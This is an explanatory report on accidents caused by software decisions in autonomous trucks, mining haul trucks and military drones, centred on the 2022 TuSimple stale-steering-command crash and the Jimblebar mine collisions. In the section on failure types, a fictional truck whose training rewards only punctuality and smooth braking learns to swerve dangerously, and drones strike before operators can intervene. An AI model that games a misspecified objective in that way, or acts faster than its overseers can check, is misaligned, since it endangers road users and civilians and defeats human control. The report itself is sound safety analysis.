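# Accidents caused by AI decisions in autonomous trucks and military drones, and the dispute over regulation and research

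## How autonomous trucks and drones make decisions, and how the decisions fail

An autonomous truck is a heavy truck that drives itself for all or part of a trip. A military drone is an uncrewed military aircraft or vessel steered by a person or by software. Driverless trucks now haul freight on Texas highways, and armed drones that can reportedly find targets by themselves have flown in Russia's war against Ukraine. These machines have caused collisions, injuries and deaths, some of them because the software chose or carried out the wrong action.

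A decision failure is a harmful action that the system's own software selected or carried out. The software may have relied on a learned model, which is trained on large numbers of examples, or on fixed rules that engineers wrote. Many machines use both. An outsider can rarely tell from the wreckage whether a decision failure took place, because the machine reaches each action through several steps. An error can occur at any step, and a person may influence some of them.

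### The chain in a truck

Aurora, an American company, runs driverless freight trucks in Texas and expected to have more than 200 in operation by the end of 2026 (Autonomous Vehicle International, 2026). Aurora has described its software at some length, but its descriptions are partly advertising. They show how the company intends the trucks to work and are poor evidence of how often the trucks make mistakes.

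The decision process starts with sensing. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes three kinds of sensor in the company's automated driving system, the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is on. Cameras detect the color of traffic lights, signs and lane markings. Radar sends out radio waves and works well in rain and fog. Lidar sends out laser light and measures distance from the reflections. Aurora's long-range lidar reaches more than 450 meters and also directly measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. A truck at 65 miles per hour covers about 29 meters a second, so a range of 450 meters gives it about 15 seconds of warning before it reaches a stationary object.

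Classification comes next. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes two layers. The main layer sorts objects into known categories such as vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, while a neural network (a common type of learned model) keeps re-estimating where each one is and how it is moving. Anything that fits no category goes to a program called the Remainder Explainer, which gives it a learned "avoidance score" based on its size, likely material and motion. A cinder block should score high and a plastic bag low. Aurora reports that one of its trucks near El Paso drove around a charred trailer partly blocking the lane, although the system's training had included no such object.

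The software then has to predict what everyone else on the road will do, and a wrong prediction can be dangerous even when the sensors work perfectly. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at the US road safety agency, gives an example in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn across traffic, predicted that an oncoming car was about to turn, and stopped in the middle of the intersection. The other car was going too fast to turn and drove straight into the robotaxi, injuring passengers in both vehicles.

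The planning stage selects the truck's course of action. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes Aurora's method as proposing and ranking. The software generates a broad set of paths that a truck could physically drive, scores each one, and starts to follow the path with the highest score. It repeats this many times per second with new sensor data. The scoring function is learned mostly from recordings of expert human drivers. In the standard form of this method, if R(p, s) is the score of path p in scene s, the probability that an expert would choose p is proportional to e raised to the power R(p, s). A path that scores one point higher than another is therefore treated as about 2.7 times as likely. Training adjusts R to make the paths that the experts drove as probable as possible. For situations that no expert has faced, people label the better choice in simulated scenes.

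Some driving judgments are learned because a list of logical statements can't capture them. In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2024), gives the example of a lane change into a small gap, where the software must judge whether the driver behind is slowing down to make room or for some other reason. But a model that imitates people also picks up their bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs, so Aurora writes the hard rules of the road in by hand. The truck must stop at red lights and must not leave the roadway. Bagnell adds rules for rare dangers like wrong-way traffic on an interstate, for which recordings of good driving barely exist. These rules still depend on the learned steps before them, so a rule about red lights does nothing if the software has read the light as green.

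The last step, control, turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Fixed formulas for this job existed long before machine learning. A fault monitor runs alongside all the steps, with a preset response to each type of breakdown. After a tire blowout, for instance, the truck should check its remaining systems and pull over when it safely can.

Not every company divides the work this way. In the newer design described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which concerns cars, training adjusts all the links together, but the system still produces readable intermediate results, such as a list of objects, that engineers can use for safety checks. Such results are also very useful for investigating accidents. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, gives the example of a truck that fails to move off at a green light. It may have missed the light,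 misread its color, wrongly expected another car to run a red, or made a bad choice. With readable results, an engineer can find out which. With a single undivided model that turns sensor data straight into commands, he argues, engineers can only find more training data, retrain and hope that fixes the problem. Bagnell works for a company that sells the divided design, and he concedes that even with that design, the records may show that the software took the light to be red without showing why.

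### The chain in a drone

Much less is public about armed drones. The V2U is a Russian loitering munition, a drone that can wait over an area and then crash into its target. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Its sensors and software let it work where jamming cuts the radio link, and it can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack a target without an operator. That account comes from Russia's wartime enemy and doesn't specify which parts of the system are learned. Small drones usually use learned models to recognize objects in camera images and fixed control equations to stay stable.

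The V2U's decision steps resemble the truck's, but a truck recognizes objects mainly to avoid them, and its worst mistake is failing to detect one. The V2U recognizes objects to find one to hit, so a false match can kill someone. A correct match can also kill civilians standing next to the target if the software has no way to detect them.

### Who can step in

How much a person can do about such a mistake depends on the arrangement between operator and machine. Four arrangements cover most cases, though lawyers and governments dispute the exact definitions for weapons. The drone examples come from Just Security.

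| Arrangement | What the person does | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote control | Steers the machine and decides each action | Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition, for most of the flight |
| Human approval ("in the loop") | Approves or refuses each action that the software proposes | The Altius, a drone from the US firm Anduril, as its chief executive described its use in 2023 |
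| Human power to stop ("on the loop") | Watches, and can intervene while the software acts | The Altius as Anduril has marketed it; a truck with a safety driver |
| Full autonomy | Switches the machine on and leaves the decisions to it | The V2U, by the Ukrainian account; an Aurora truck in driverless mode |

The Altius appears twice because the same hardware can operate under different rules. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but operators reportedly still made the final decision on each strike. A machine can also change category in mid-flight. The Switchblade's operator gave up control for the final dive, when the weapon could follow its chosen target without a data link. Accounts of what happened can also conflict. A 2021 United Nations report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to its operator. Some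 analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. Its manufacturer disputes that and says a human operator carries out precision strikes with the drone.

How much control a person has over an autonomous truck depends on their role. A safety driver sits in the cab, watches the road and takes over when the system errs. Aurora's remote staff can see the sensor feeds and send suggestions, but they cannot drive the truck, and the software follows a suggestion only when it can do so safely. Aurora has also put observers in its cabs at the request of the truck maker Paccar. A company spokesperson told Heavy Duty Trucking that observers neither operate the truck nor intervene while it is in driverless mode, so a person in the front seat is not necessarily supervising the truck.

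### Three kinds of failure

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, divides AI failures into three kinds. Arnold and Toner credit this scheme to the safety team at the AI company DeepMind. Their examples are fictional, and so is the first example of each kind below.

A robustness failure happens when abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. Suppose a truck has learned to recognize trailers by their flat, painted backs. At dusk it comes up behind a polished steel tanker, its cameras pick up a reflection of empty road, and it doesn't slow down. Something similar happened in March 2023, when a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. According to the company's explanation, reported by IEEE Spectrum, a faulty model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions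 of a normal bus. The lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the model discarded the lidar data, so having the extra sensor didn't help.

In a failure of specification, the system pursues a goal subtly different from the one its designers intended. For example, a freight company might train its planning software with penalties for late arrival and hard braking, since both cost money. The truck then learns to swerve around slowing traffic when it should brake, and it eventually cuts off a motorcyclist. No part has broken, and the truck drives smoothly and on time as it was trained to, but the company forgot to penalize dangerous maneuvers.

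A failure of assurance occurs when nobody can adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. For example, an operator might be supervising twelve drones when the software on one of them marks a delivery van as a missile launcher. Her screen shows a colored box and a four-second countdown, and the drone strikes before she finds the right camera feed. She formally had the power to stop the strike, but not enough time to use it. Arnold and Toner give several reasons to expect such failures. Modern AI systems face too many possible situations for exhaustive testing, and spot checks can establish that a system behaves acceptably on average but give engineers little information about extreme cases. People who work with a system that is usually right also tend to stop checking it.

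One accident can involve more than one kind of failure. The van accident in the last example began as a failure of robustness, when the software misread an image, and became a failure of assurance when the operator could not correct it in time. Any of these failures is worse in a large fleet, because every truck running the same software has the same flaw.

### Ordinary faults behind "AI" accidents

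CSET's scheme is about AI, but many accidents with autonomous machines have more mundane causes. A vehicle can do something dangerous because a message between two computers arrives late or a programmer has mixed up two units of measurement, without any learned model being at fault. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists human error, malfunctions, degraded communications and "software coding errors" among the possible causes of failure. The 2023 version has a similar list, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. None of those causes requires machine learning. Arnold and Toner illustrate the dangers of rushed development with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing hundreds of people, but they point out that the aircraft does not use machine learning.

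Press coverage and even expert accounts tend to blur the distinction between a wrong guess by a trained model and a mistake in hand-written code. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings blames "faulty software" for four crashes, including the Cruise collision with the bus and a TuSimple truck's crash into a concrete barrier. She argues that automation has moved human error from driving to programming, where mistakes stay hidden until something triggers them. That seems right, but the two kinds of failure need different repairs. More training data might have improved the Cruise model's handling of articulated buses, though it would not fix a coding error. Both count as decision failures because the machine's own software produced the harmful action.

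### Which accidents count

Under this definition, the report includes cases in which the software's own action contributed to the harm, even if it was not the only cause. A case can therefore qualify when a safety driver was also inattentive. The report excludes crashes under a person's manual control and drone strikes that hit exactly what the operator had chosen.

The fatal crash of a Tesla Semi, an electric heavy truck, apparently did not involve self-driving software. At around 7:20 on the morning of June 28, 2026, the truck hit two vehicles stopped at a red light on U.S. 50 in Dayton, Nevada. A married couple died at the scene and a third person suffered life-threatening injuries. Electrek's *Tesla Semi involved in first fatal crash, killing 2 in Nevada* (2026) identified the truck from photographs before police had officially released its make, and inferred that the driver was "in full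 manual control". Tesla does not offer its Full Self-Driving system on the Semi, although someone had spotted one with test hardware for it in California three days before the crash. The county sheriff's office said early statements at the scene suggested the driver might have fallen asleep, but Carscoops' *First Tesla Semi Fatal Crash Kills Two At A Nevada Red Light* noted that state police had not confirmed this. CCJ's *Tesla Semi involved in first fatal crash in Nevada highway collision* (2026) reported that investigators had not determined a cause and that nobody had been charged.

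CCJ and Carscoops describe the Semi as having automatic emergency braking, which is designed for this situation, but it was unclear whether the system detected the stopped cars or activated before the impact. Electrek is less sure what the truck's braking system can do, because Tesla has never published a safety specification for it. If the brake failed to engage, that would be serious for Tesla and for regulators. It would still differ from a decision failure of an automated driving system, which is responsible for all of the driving, including when to brake, because an emergency brake only backs up a human driver who has made a mistake.

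On the evidence so far, the Dayton crash is excluded. But first statements are weak evidence, whether or not they implicate the software. After another fatal crash, in Texas, the driver of a Tesla car told police that the vehicle was on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Global News' *Tesla driver in fatal Texas crash pressed accelerator 100%, NTSB probe says* (2026). The Dayton crash would still pass the test if data from the Semi showed that software was steering it or setting its speed, and that this contributed to the collision.

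## The TuSimple truck crash in Arizona, 2022

The crash of a TuSimple truck in Tucson passes that test, although the company blamed its own crew. The truck hit only a concrete barrier, and no one was injured. A leaked video, a company filing to regulators and a newspaper's description of an internal report all cover the same few seconds, so this fault is easier to follow than most.

TuSimple, which started in San Diego in 2015, was then one of the leading developers of driverless trucks. In December 2021 one of its trucks drove 80 miles from Tucson to the Phoenix area with nobody in the cab. TuSimple's *2021 Annual Report* (2022) counted seven such runs and described the company's technology as mature enough to remove the human driver safely. In March 2022, the month before the crash, TuSimple's founder, Xiaodi Hou, told CNBC that the company had "no unconquered technical challenges on the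 table".

### What happened on Interstate 10

On April 6, 2022, at about 4 p.m., an International LT 625 heavy truck was traveling west on Interstate 10 at 65 miles per hour. The road was dry, and the federal crash data listed "no unusual conditions", according to Land Line's *TuSimple truck incident leads to investor lawsuit*. A safety driver and a test engineer were in the cab. The automated driving system had disengaged a few minutes earlier, so a person was steering.

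The two employees then tried to switch the system back on without rebooting it properly first, according to the internal company report described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022). The system still held a left-turn command from about two and a half minutes earlier and carried it out. *TuSimple’s Self-Driving Semi Truck Crash Veers Into Renewed Scrutiny* (DeMattia, 2022) describes the video leaked to a trucking channel on YouTube, in which a test driver reaches over to activate the system and the truck immediately jerks to the left. It cuts across the next lane and nearly clips a pickup truck while the driver frantically turns the wheel to the right. The driver countersteered too late to keep the truck's left front tire and the body panel beside it from touching the concrete barrier.

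At a steady 65 miles per hour, a truck travels about 2.7 miles in two and a half minutes, so if the left turn had ever made sense, it was nearly three miles earlier. The Journal's article does not explain why the software issued the command to turn left.

Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the safety driver had reacted as quickly as anyone could realistically hope. In *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022), on his blog Safe Autonomy, he attributed the lack of injuries to luck, since the truck would have hit the pickup if it had been in a slightly different position.

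TuSimple gave differing accounts of the damage. In its filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, it listed a scuffed tire and damage to a radar unit that stuck out from the left side of the truck. In a later public statement, it mentioned only "a minor scrape on the truck" and said there was no property damage. Hou told financial analysts about "a few scrapes and some minor damages", according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*. Perhaps "no property damage" meant other people's property. Even so, a damaged radar unit is more than a scrape, and it is one of the sensors the truck's software relies on.

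### How an old command survives

TuSimple has not published the code involved, so the following is a plausible reconstruction based on how such systems usually work. A main computer plans the truck's path and sends steering commands many times a second to a smaller computer, the vehicle control unit, which operates the steering motor. The latest command stays in a small piece of memory, called a buffer, until the next one overwrites it. In normal driving the command in the buffer is never more than a fraction of a second old, so a programmer can easily forget that it could be older.

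When a person takes over, the control unit stops acting on the buffer, but the last command may remain there. Reduced to its essentials, a control program without safeguards looks like this:

```
every 0.01 seconds:
    if the system is engaged:
        steer to the angle stored in the buffer
```

If the crew re-engages the system before the main computer has sent anything new, the program still steers to the stored angle, which is now minutes out of date.

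A restart should remove the old command, but may not if another computer still has it in memory. Some messaging software is also designed to keep the last message and deliver it to any program that starts later. This is useful for a map, which is still correct ten minutes later, but dangerous for a steering angle, which may no longer be correct.

In TuSimple's case the restart was apparently incomplete. In a filing that Koopman reproduced on his blog, the company described the control unit as "uninitialized", which normally means it had not run the start-up routine that sets its memory to known values. According to the Journal, the company conceded in its internal report that the system should have erased the command but had not.

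On the available evidence, the crash was caused by an ordinary engineering fault, not a wrong prediction by a learned model. Industrial machinery has needed protection against such faults for decades.

### Three checks that would have stopped it

The Carnegie Mellon researchers whom the Journal consulted named three common safeguards. A safety driver should never be able to engage a system that isn't working properly. The truck should not respond to commands that are even a couple of hundredths of a second old. And it should never be able to turn so sharply at 65 miles per hour. Adding these, along with a step that empties the buffer, takes only a few more lines:

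```
when the crew asks to engage:
    erase the stored command
    if any computer is not ready, or no new command arrives:
        refuse, and leave the driver in control

every 0.01 seconds while engaged:
    age = time now - time stamped on the command
    if age < 0 or age > 0.02 seconds:
        ignore the command and start the fallback
    else if the angle is too sharp for the current speed:
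        ignore the command and start the fallback
    else:
        steer to the angle
```

The fallback might be to sound an alarm and hold the lane until the driver takes over, because a truck that stopped steering at highway speed would also be dangerous.

Erasing the buffer is the most direct remedy, since it leaves no old command for the truck to follow, but it only works if engineers have found every place a copy might survive. The timestamp check works even if they missed one, because it rejects any command more than two hundredths of a second old. The command in Tucson was about two and a half minutes old, some 7,500 times that limit. At 65 miles per hour a truck moves about 0.6 meters in two hundredths of a second, so a command that passes the check was made for almost exactly the truck's current position.

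The code also rejects negative ages because a restart can set the clock back to zero. A command stamped before the restart then appears to come from the future, so its age is negative, and a check that only required the age to be less than 0.02 would accept it. Timestamps also require the two computers' clocks to agree closely. Many control systems therefore number their messages as well, so that a receiver can recognize a repeated or missing one without consulting a clock.

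A steering limit that depends on speed could easily block sharp turns on an interstate while still allowing them at street corners. For gentle turns, the sideways acceleration of a vehicle is roughly v²δ/L, where v is its speed, δ the angle of the front wheels in radians and L the distance between the front and rear axles. If v is 29 meters per second (65 miles per hour) and L is 6 meters, a reasonable assumption for a long-distance truck, each degree of steering produces about 2.4 meters per second squared, or a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. A heavily loaded truck can tip over at not much more than a third of the acceleration of gravity. A truck on an interstate therefore almost never has a reason to turn its front wheels by more than one degree, while a turn at a street corner may take 20 degrees or more.

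However, a truck that holds even one degree of steering at that speed moves a full lane sideways in less than two seconds. If the software had only reduced an excessive command to the permitted maximum, the truck would still have left its lane, but more slowly, and the driver would have had a better chance of correcting it. Rejecting the command outright is safer. The other checks are also needed, because only they would have caught an old command that called for a gentle turn within the steering limit.

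In its filing, TuSimple described one change after the crash. The system would no longer try to engage unless it was fully functional, which matches the first of the researchers' safeguards. A former TuSimple engineer told the Journal that the change was long overdue. It is not clear from the filing whether the company also added an age check or a steering limit, and in its public statement it mentioned only "new automated system checks".

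### Whose error was it?

In the summer of 2022, TuSimple attributed the crash to human error, saying that two trained employees had tried to re-engage the system without completing the necessary steps. This seems to describe accurately how the sequence began, and nothing in the internal report contradicts it. If the crew had rebooted the system properly, the truck would presumably have stayed in its lane.

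The Carnegie Mellon researchers replied that the automated driving system turned the wheel, and that it was misleading to blame the whole accident on a person. TuSimple's own filing supports the first point. In it, the company wrote that the truck swerved because the control unit had turned the steering. The people in the cab were trying to engage the system, not turn left, and a system that is not ready to drive should not engage.

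Either avoiding the crew's mistake or having a working check on the age of commands would have prevented the swerve. The software flaw is easier to fix, because a software check runs every time, while people sometimes forget steps however well they are trained. If the crews of 50 trucks each re-engaged the system ten times a day, 250 days a year, they would do so 125,000 times a year. If they skipped a step only once in 10,000 attempts, it would still happen about twelve times a year, and each time the truck might swerve across a highway. Koopman made the same argument without the numbers, saying that people never follow procedures perfectly and that this hazard was too serious to leave to a procedure alone. He asked whether the company had required a two-person checklist before engagement and, if so, why the crew hadn't followed it.

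He also thought the episode looked like a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a machine they had little power to control. The term fits the safety driver much better than it fits the crew as a whole, since somebody skipped the reboot. In the last seconds, the driver had to notice a sudden turn, grasp that the machine had caused it and countersteer before a heavy truck could cross a lane and a shoulder.

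The phrase "human error" is ambiguous in road safety. A federal survey of crashes assigned the "critical reason" to drivers in 94 percent of cases, but the agency behind it said it did not intend to blame the driver in any of them, according to a passage quoted by Shetty (2023). People often cite the figure as proof that automation would prevent nearly all crashes. TuSimple's explanation has a similar problem. It includes the human action just before the swerve but omits the earlier human decision, by whoever designed the control software, to let the truck act on a command no matter how old it was.

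TuSimple also argued in the filing that it had no duty to report the crash under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. It maintained that the automated driving system "was not in operation" during the 30 seconds before the truck touched the barrier. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the filing. The argument makes sense only if "in operation" means "working correctly", and under that reading a company could leave out the crashes in which its system had malfunctioned. To its credit, TuSimple filed the report anyway, and the public learned of the crash from it.

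The company later moved closer to its critics' view, acknowledging that its computer system and the safety driver were both responsible, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*. This is close to right, but it is odd to name only the driver, since both the driver and the engineer tried to engage the system, according to the filing. Under the definition used here, the crash is a decision failure because the truck's own software carried out the harmful turn, although the crew's mistake made that possible.

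### Was it an isolated mistake?

In a statement quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022), TuSimple defended itself by saying that this was the first road incident for which it had been responsible in seven years and 7.2 million miles of testing. It contrasted this with more than 500,000 crashes a year involving large trucks in the United States, and called its record "many times better" than that of trucks with human drivers.

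The comparison is weak. The national figure is a count for all large trucks, not adjusted for the miles they drove. It also includes crashes that other drivers caused, while TuSimple counted only those for which it accepted responsibility. TuSimple also had people in its cabs for nearly all of its 7.2 million miles, ready to prevent crashes that its software would otherwise have had. And one crash is too few to estimate a rate precisely. One crash in 7.2 million miles is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between one per 1.3 million miles and one per 280 million.

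Former employees familiar with the matter told the Journal that safety drivers had complained that turning the steering wheel did not always shut off the self-driving system, as it is supposed to, and that managers dismissed their concerns. If that mechanism had failed on April 6, the driver would have been turning the wheel against the force of the steering motor. Koopman wondered whether such a failure had contributed to the crash, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and TuSimple's filing says the driver took control of the steering.

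The Journal's sources also said that the company had set a goal of 500 practice runs before its first driverless trip but went ahead after completing fewer than half. A spokesman replied that TuSimple had dealt with "any and all legitimate concerns" before the trip. John Lindland, once the company's top safety official, alleged in a lawsuit that it fired him for refusing to sign off on safety standards it had not met. TuSimple denied this. Most of these claims come from anonymous or aggrieved former employees, so they deserve some skepticism, but they are fairly consistent with the crash. Patient testing would probably have revealed what happens when someone re-engages the system too early, because that is one of the more obvious mistakes a crew could make.

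### What the government examined

Two federal agencies had an interest in the crash. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) supervises companies that run trucks and buses. NHTSA oversees vehicle safety and can seek recalls of defective designs.

FMCSA wrote to TuSimple on May 26, 2022 to open a "safety compliance investigation". The letter mentioned the crash, but the stated purpose was broader. FMCSA would examine the company's operations and "determine the level of safety within your transport operation", as quoted by DeMattia. The Journal reported that NHTSA was joining the investigation. Officials from both agencies visited the company's site in Tucson.

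On March 2, 2023, TuSimple (2023) announced that FMCSA, which is responsible for trucking operations, had closed its investigation without any penalty, and that NHTSA, which is responsible for vehicle design, had not opened one. The announcement gives no official finding about the cause of the crash, and FMCSA's decision not to penalize the company is not a judgment that its steering software was sound. The FreightWaves headline that put TuSimple "in the clear" therefore goes too far. TuSimple had changed the software by then, which may have made further action seem unnecessary.

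TuSimple had also hired a former acting head of its regulator. Jim Mullen left FMCSA in August 2020 after about ten months as acting administrator, and TuSimple announced a month later that he was joining the company, Land Line reported. He decided to leave TuSimple shortly after investors sued it in August 2022. There is no public evidence that his connection to FMCSA affected the investigation, though the question would have been easier to dismiss if the agency had published its reasoning.

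### What became of TuSimple

The crash hurt TuSimple's standing with its partners. Navistar, which planned to build trucks around TuSimple's technology, apparently learned of the crash when the public did. Navistar vice president Michael Grahe said the company was "not fully happy with the transparency of this situation", according to FreightWaves' *Truck Tech*. The partnership ended late in 2022. Torc Robotics, a rival developer, reviewed its own operations and made changes because of the crash, but its chief executive considered the changes too technical to explain to a layman.

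TuSimple's independent directors fired Hou as chief executive at the end of October. Ten days later Hou and his co-founder, Mo Chen, used their voting power to remove those directors and brought back the previous chief executive, Cheng Lu. In December the company laid off about 350 people, a quarter of its workforce. A year later it announced that it was winding down its autonomous driving operations in the United States.

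Investors had meanwhile sued TuSimple, accusing it of exaggerating the safety of its technology and concealing its insiders' ties to Hydron, a Chinese competitor. The company agreed to settle for $189 million in August 2024 without admitting wrongdoing, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple plans to settle federal fraud lawsuit for $189M*. The settlement covered both sets of accusations, so the amount can't be attributed to the crash alone. Still, it was a far greater consequence for TuSimple than anything the safety regulators did. A separate $6 million fine resolved a national security case unrelated to the crash.

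TuSimple renamed itself CreateAI in December 2024. According to CreateAI's *Annual Report* (2026), the company has about 210 employees and now develops video games and animation, but still hopes to earn money from its old driving technology and data.

Hou later founded another driverless truck company, Bot Auto, which CreateAI has sued over trade secrets. In September 2026, a Texas appeals court considering a temporary injunction against Bot Auto found evidence that the two companies' systems differ considerably. Brown (2026) explains in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* that TuSimple relied on several neural networks that needed large amounts of hand-labeled road data, while Bot Auto uses one network of a newer type that needs far less. A newer network may well recognize hazards better, but preventing another crash like the one in Tucson would still require a separate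 check that each steering command is current.

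## Driverless mining trucks and the collision with a water cart

Mining companies control who enters their roads, so they could use driverless trucks years before freight companies did. The trucks carry ore and waste rock around open-pit mines, and a large one weighs about 400 tonnes. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a review funded by the US government's institute for workplace safety, reports that about 1,070 were operating worldwide in 2022, two-thirds of them in Australia. In 2014, a driverless truck collided with a crewed water cart at a mine in Western Australia and injured the cart's driver. The truck was making a turn that existed on the mine's computer map but had no signs or markings on the ground.

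### How the trucks share the roads

An autonomous haulage system consists of central software, a computer on each truck and a radio network. Before any truck can move, staff survey the pit and build a virtual model of it, with lanes, loading areas and dumping points. Pascoe et al. (2023) interviewed 25 employees of a Western Australian mine for *From truck driver to systems engineer* and found that this was one of the jobs automation left to people. A control room then assigns each truck a task, such as collecting a load from a particular excavator, and the truck follows the lanes in the model to get there.

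As each truck drives, the software reserves the stretch of road ahead of it, and no other driverless truck can enter that stretch until the first has cleared it. The mine's screens show the reserved stretch as a line in front of the truck, called the permission line.

Dozers, graders and water carts, which spray the roads to keep dust down, still have drivers. Each of these vehicles carries a unit that broadcasts its position and a screen that shows nearby trucks and their permission lines. The system also draws a protective zone around the vehicle, and a truck brakes if the zone touches its reserved path. A vehicle without this equipment needs an escort. The trucks also have lidar and radar, but *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) reports that trucks at the mine it studied could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a road divider and braked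 for both.

The software can keep an autonomous truck off a stretch of road, but it can only inform a human driver, who has to read the screen correctly. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reviewed the incident summaries that Western Australia's regulator published for 2010 to May 2021. They found 18 cases in which a crewed vehicle strayed into a truck's reserved path, and seven ended in a collision. In March 2016, the driver of a water cart saw an approaching truck on the screen, decided there was enough room, and collided with it. In June 2019, another water cart driver misread a truck's position on the display and stopped three meters from it. A third driver was so absorbed in the screen, mounted between the front seats, that he lost track of the traffic outside.

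### The collision at Jimblebar

The best official account of the 2014 accident is WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, which omits the date and the name of the mine. Haight and Burgess-Limerick match the report to an entry in the regulator's database for August 16, 2014, and identify the mine as Jimblebar, an iron ore mine that the Australian company BHP operates in the Pilbara region.

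The trucks were hauling waste rock on the night shift. A control room operator directed one to turn right at an intersection and drive around a loop to get into position under an excavator's bucket. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know the truck was about to turn, recognized the truck's path too late and tried to get clear. The truck was moving at about 40 kilometers per hour (25 miles per hour) when it detected the water cart in its path, and it could not stop in time. The collision significantly damaged the truck and caused minor injuries to the driver.

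WorkSafe WA listed three direct causes. The two vehicles' paths intersected. Someone had released the turning loop for use in the control system, although nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told drivers what it was for. The truck could not prevent the collision, given its speed and response time. The regulator also listed two contributory causes. The mine had inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system, and the driver was not fully aware of the truck's intended path, despite having a screen that could display it.

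The release of the unmarked loop explains much more than the fact that the paths intersected, which is more a description of the collision than a cause. The driver could perhaps have spotted the turn on the screen, but had little reason to check for one where nothing on the ground marked it.

The accident only just qualifies as a decision failure, because it did not require a wrong prediction by a learned model. The truck's software carried out the turn on a person's instruction, using a map that people had approved.

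### Could the truck have stopped?

A vehicle's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes take hold plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 40 kilometers per hour, v is 11.1 meters per second. WorkSafe WA did not publish t or a, so both must be assumed. One second is a reasonable time for a computer to confirm an obstacle and for the brakes of a very heavy truck to build up force. A later incident in Canada gives a rough guide to the deceleration. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) describes an autonomous haul truck traveling at about 46 kilometers per hour that slid about 38 meters and came to rest in the opposite lane. Its average deceleration was therefore about 2.1 meters per second squared.

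With those values and a level road, the truck at Jimblebar would have needed 11 meters to react and 29 to brake, or about 40 meters in all. With a half-second reaction and better grip (3 meters per second squared), it would have needed 26 meters. At half the speed, with the original assumptions, it would have needed 13 meters, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

The water cart was also moving. If it too was traveling at 40 kilometers per hour, a truck that detected it 40 meters away would have had less than two seconds before they met, and would have needed about six to stop. The truck had to slow down before the water cart entered its path, because better brakes would not have made up the difference. Pascoe and colleagues report that, after the collision, Western Australian mines gained software that predicts where crewed vehicles are heading, so that a truck can slow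 down earlier. A cheaper safeguard would be to keep every new road closed in the control system until a supervisor confirms that the signs are up and the crews know about the road.

### Rain at Jimblebar, 2019

At about 11 p.m. on March 16, 2019, two driverless trucks collided at the same mine. An empty truck lost traction in heavy rain and slid into the path of a loaded one. The regulator told the trade publication ATN that the empty truck was moving at about 14 kilometers per hour and the loaded one at 27 (*Incidents at BHP and Fortescue mines*). Nobody was hurt. BHP blamed the rain (*BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*) and told the regulator that it had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather had changed so suddenly.

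Rain was the trigger, but the hazard was well known. Unlike a human driver, the driverless trucks at Jimblebar could not see a wet road and slow down. They depended on their traction controls and on staff to impose lower speeds in the affected area. By mid-2018, the mine had already recorded 116 driverless truck incidents involving wet or slippery roads, according to Pascoe, McGough and Jansz in the *World Safety Journal* (2022). A sudden storm is also hard to notice from a control room. One controller told Pascoe that a single person looked after about 25 trucks on average and that the work was "relentless".

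The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring BHP to have adequate controls in place while it investigated. The regulator's own guidance, Western Australia's 2015 code of practice for autonomous mining, contained only a general statement about suspending operations in adverse weather, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*.

### Restarting after a lost signal

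A driverless truck that loses its radio link stops. That is sensible, but it creates a new danger when the link comes back.

On February 11, 2019, a truck at the Australian company Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine reversed at low speed into a parked driverless truck. Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the collision did not result from any failure of the autonomous haulage system. According to the Mining.com article *Not so autonomous*, she added that the company's driverless trucks had safely traveled more than 24.7 million kilometers since 2012. CIO's *Fortescue driverless truck involved in low speed crash* (2019) reported that the company also said nobody had been at risk.

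A newspaper account quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick is hard to reconcile with Gaines's explanation. According to the account, the truck stopped when the Wi-Fi failed. When coverage returned, its lidar detected the parked truck behind it and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed into the parked truck. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that there was clearly an error of some kind, and that the outcome could have been very different if an occupied light vehicle had been behind the truck. Since the radio network is part of the haulage system, "no failure" could only be true in a very narrow sense.

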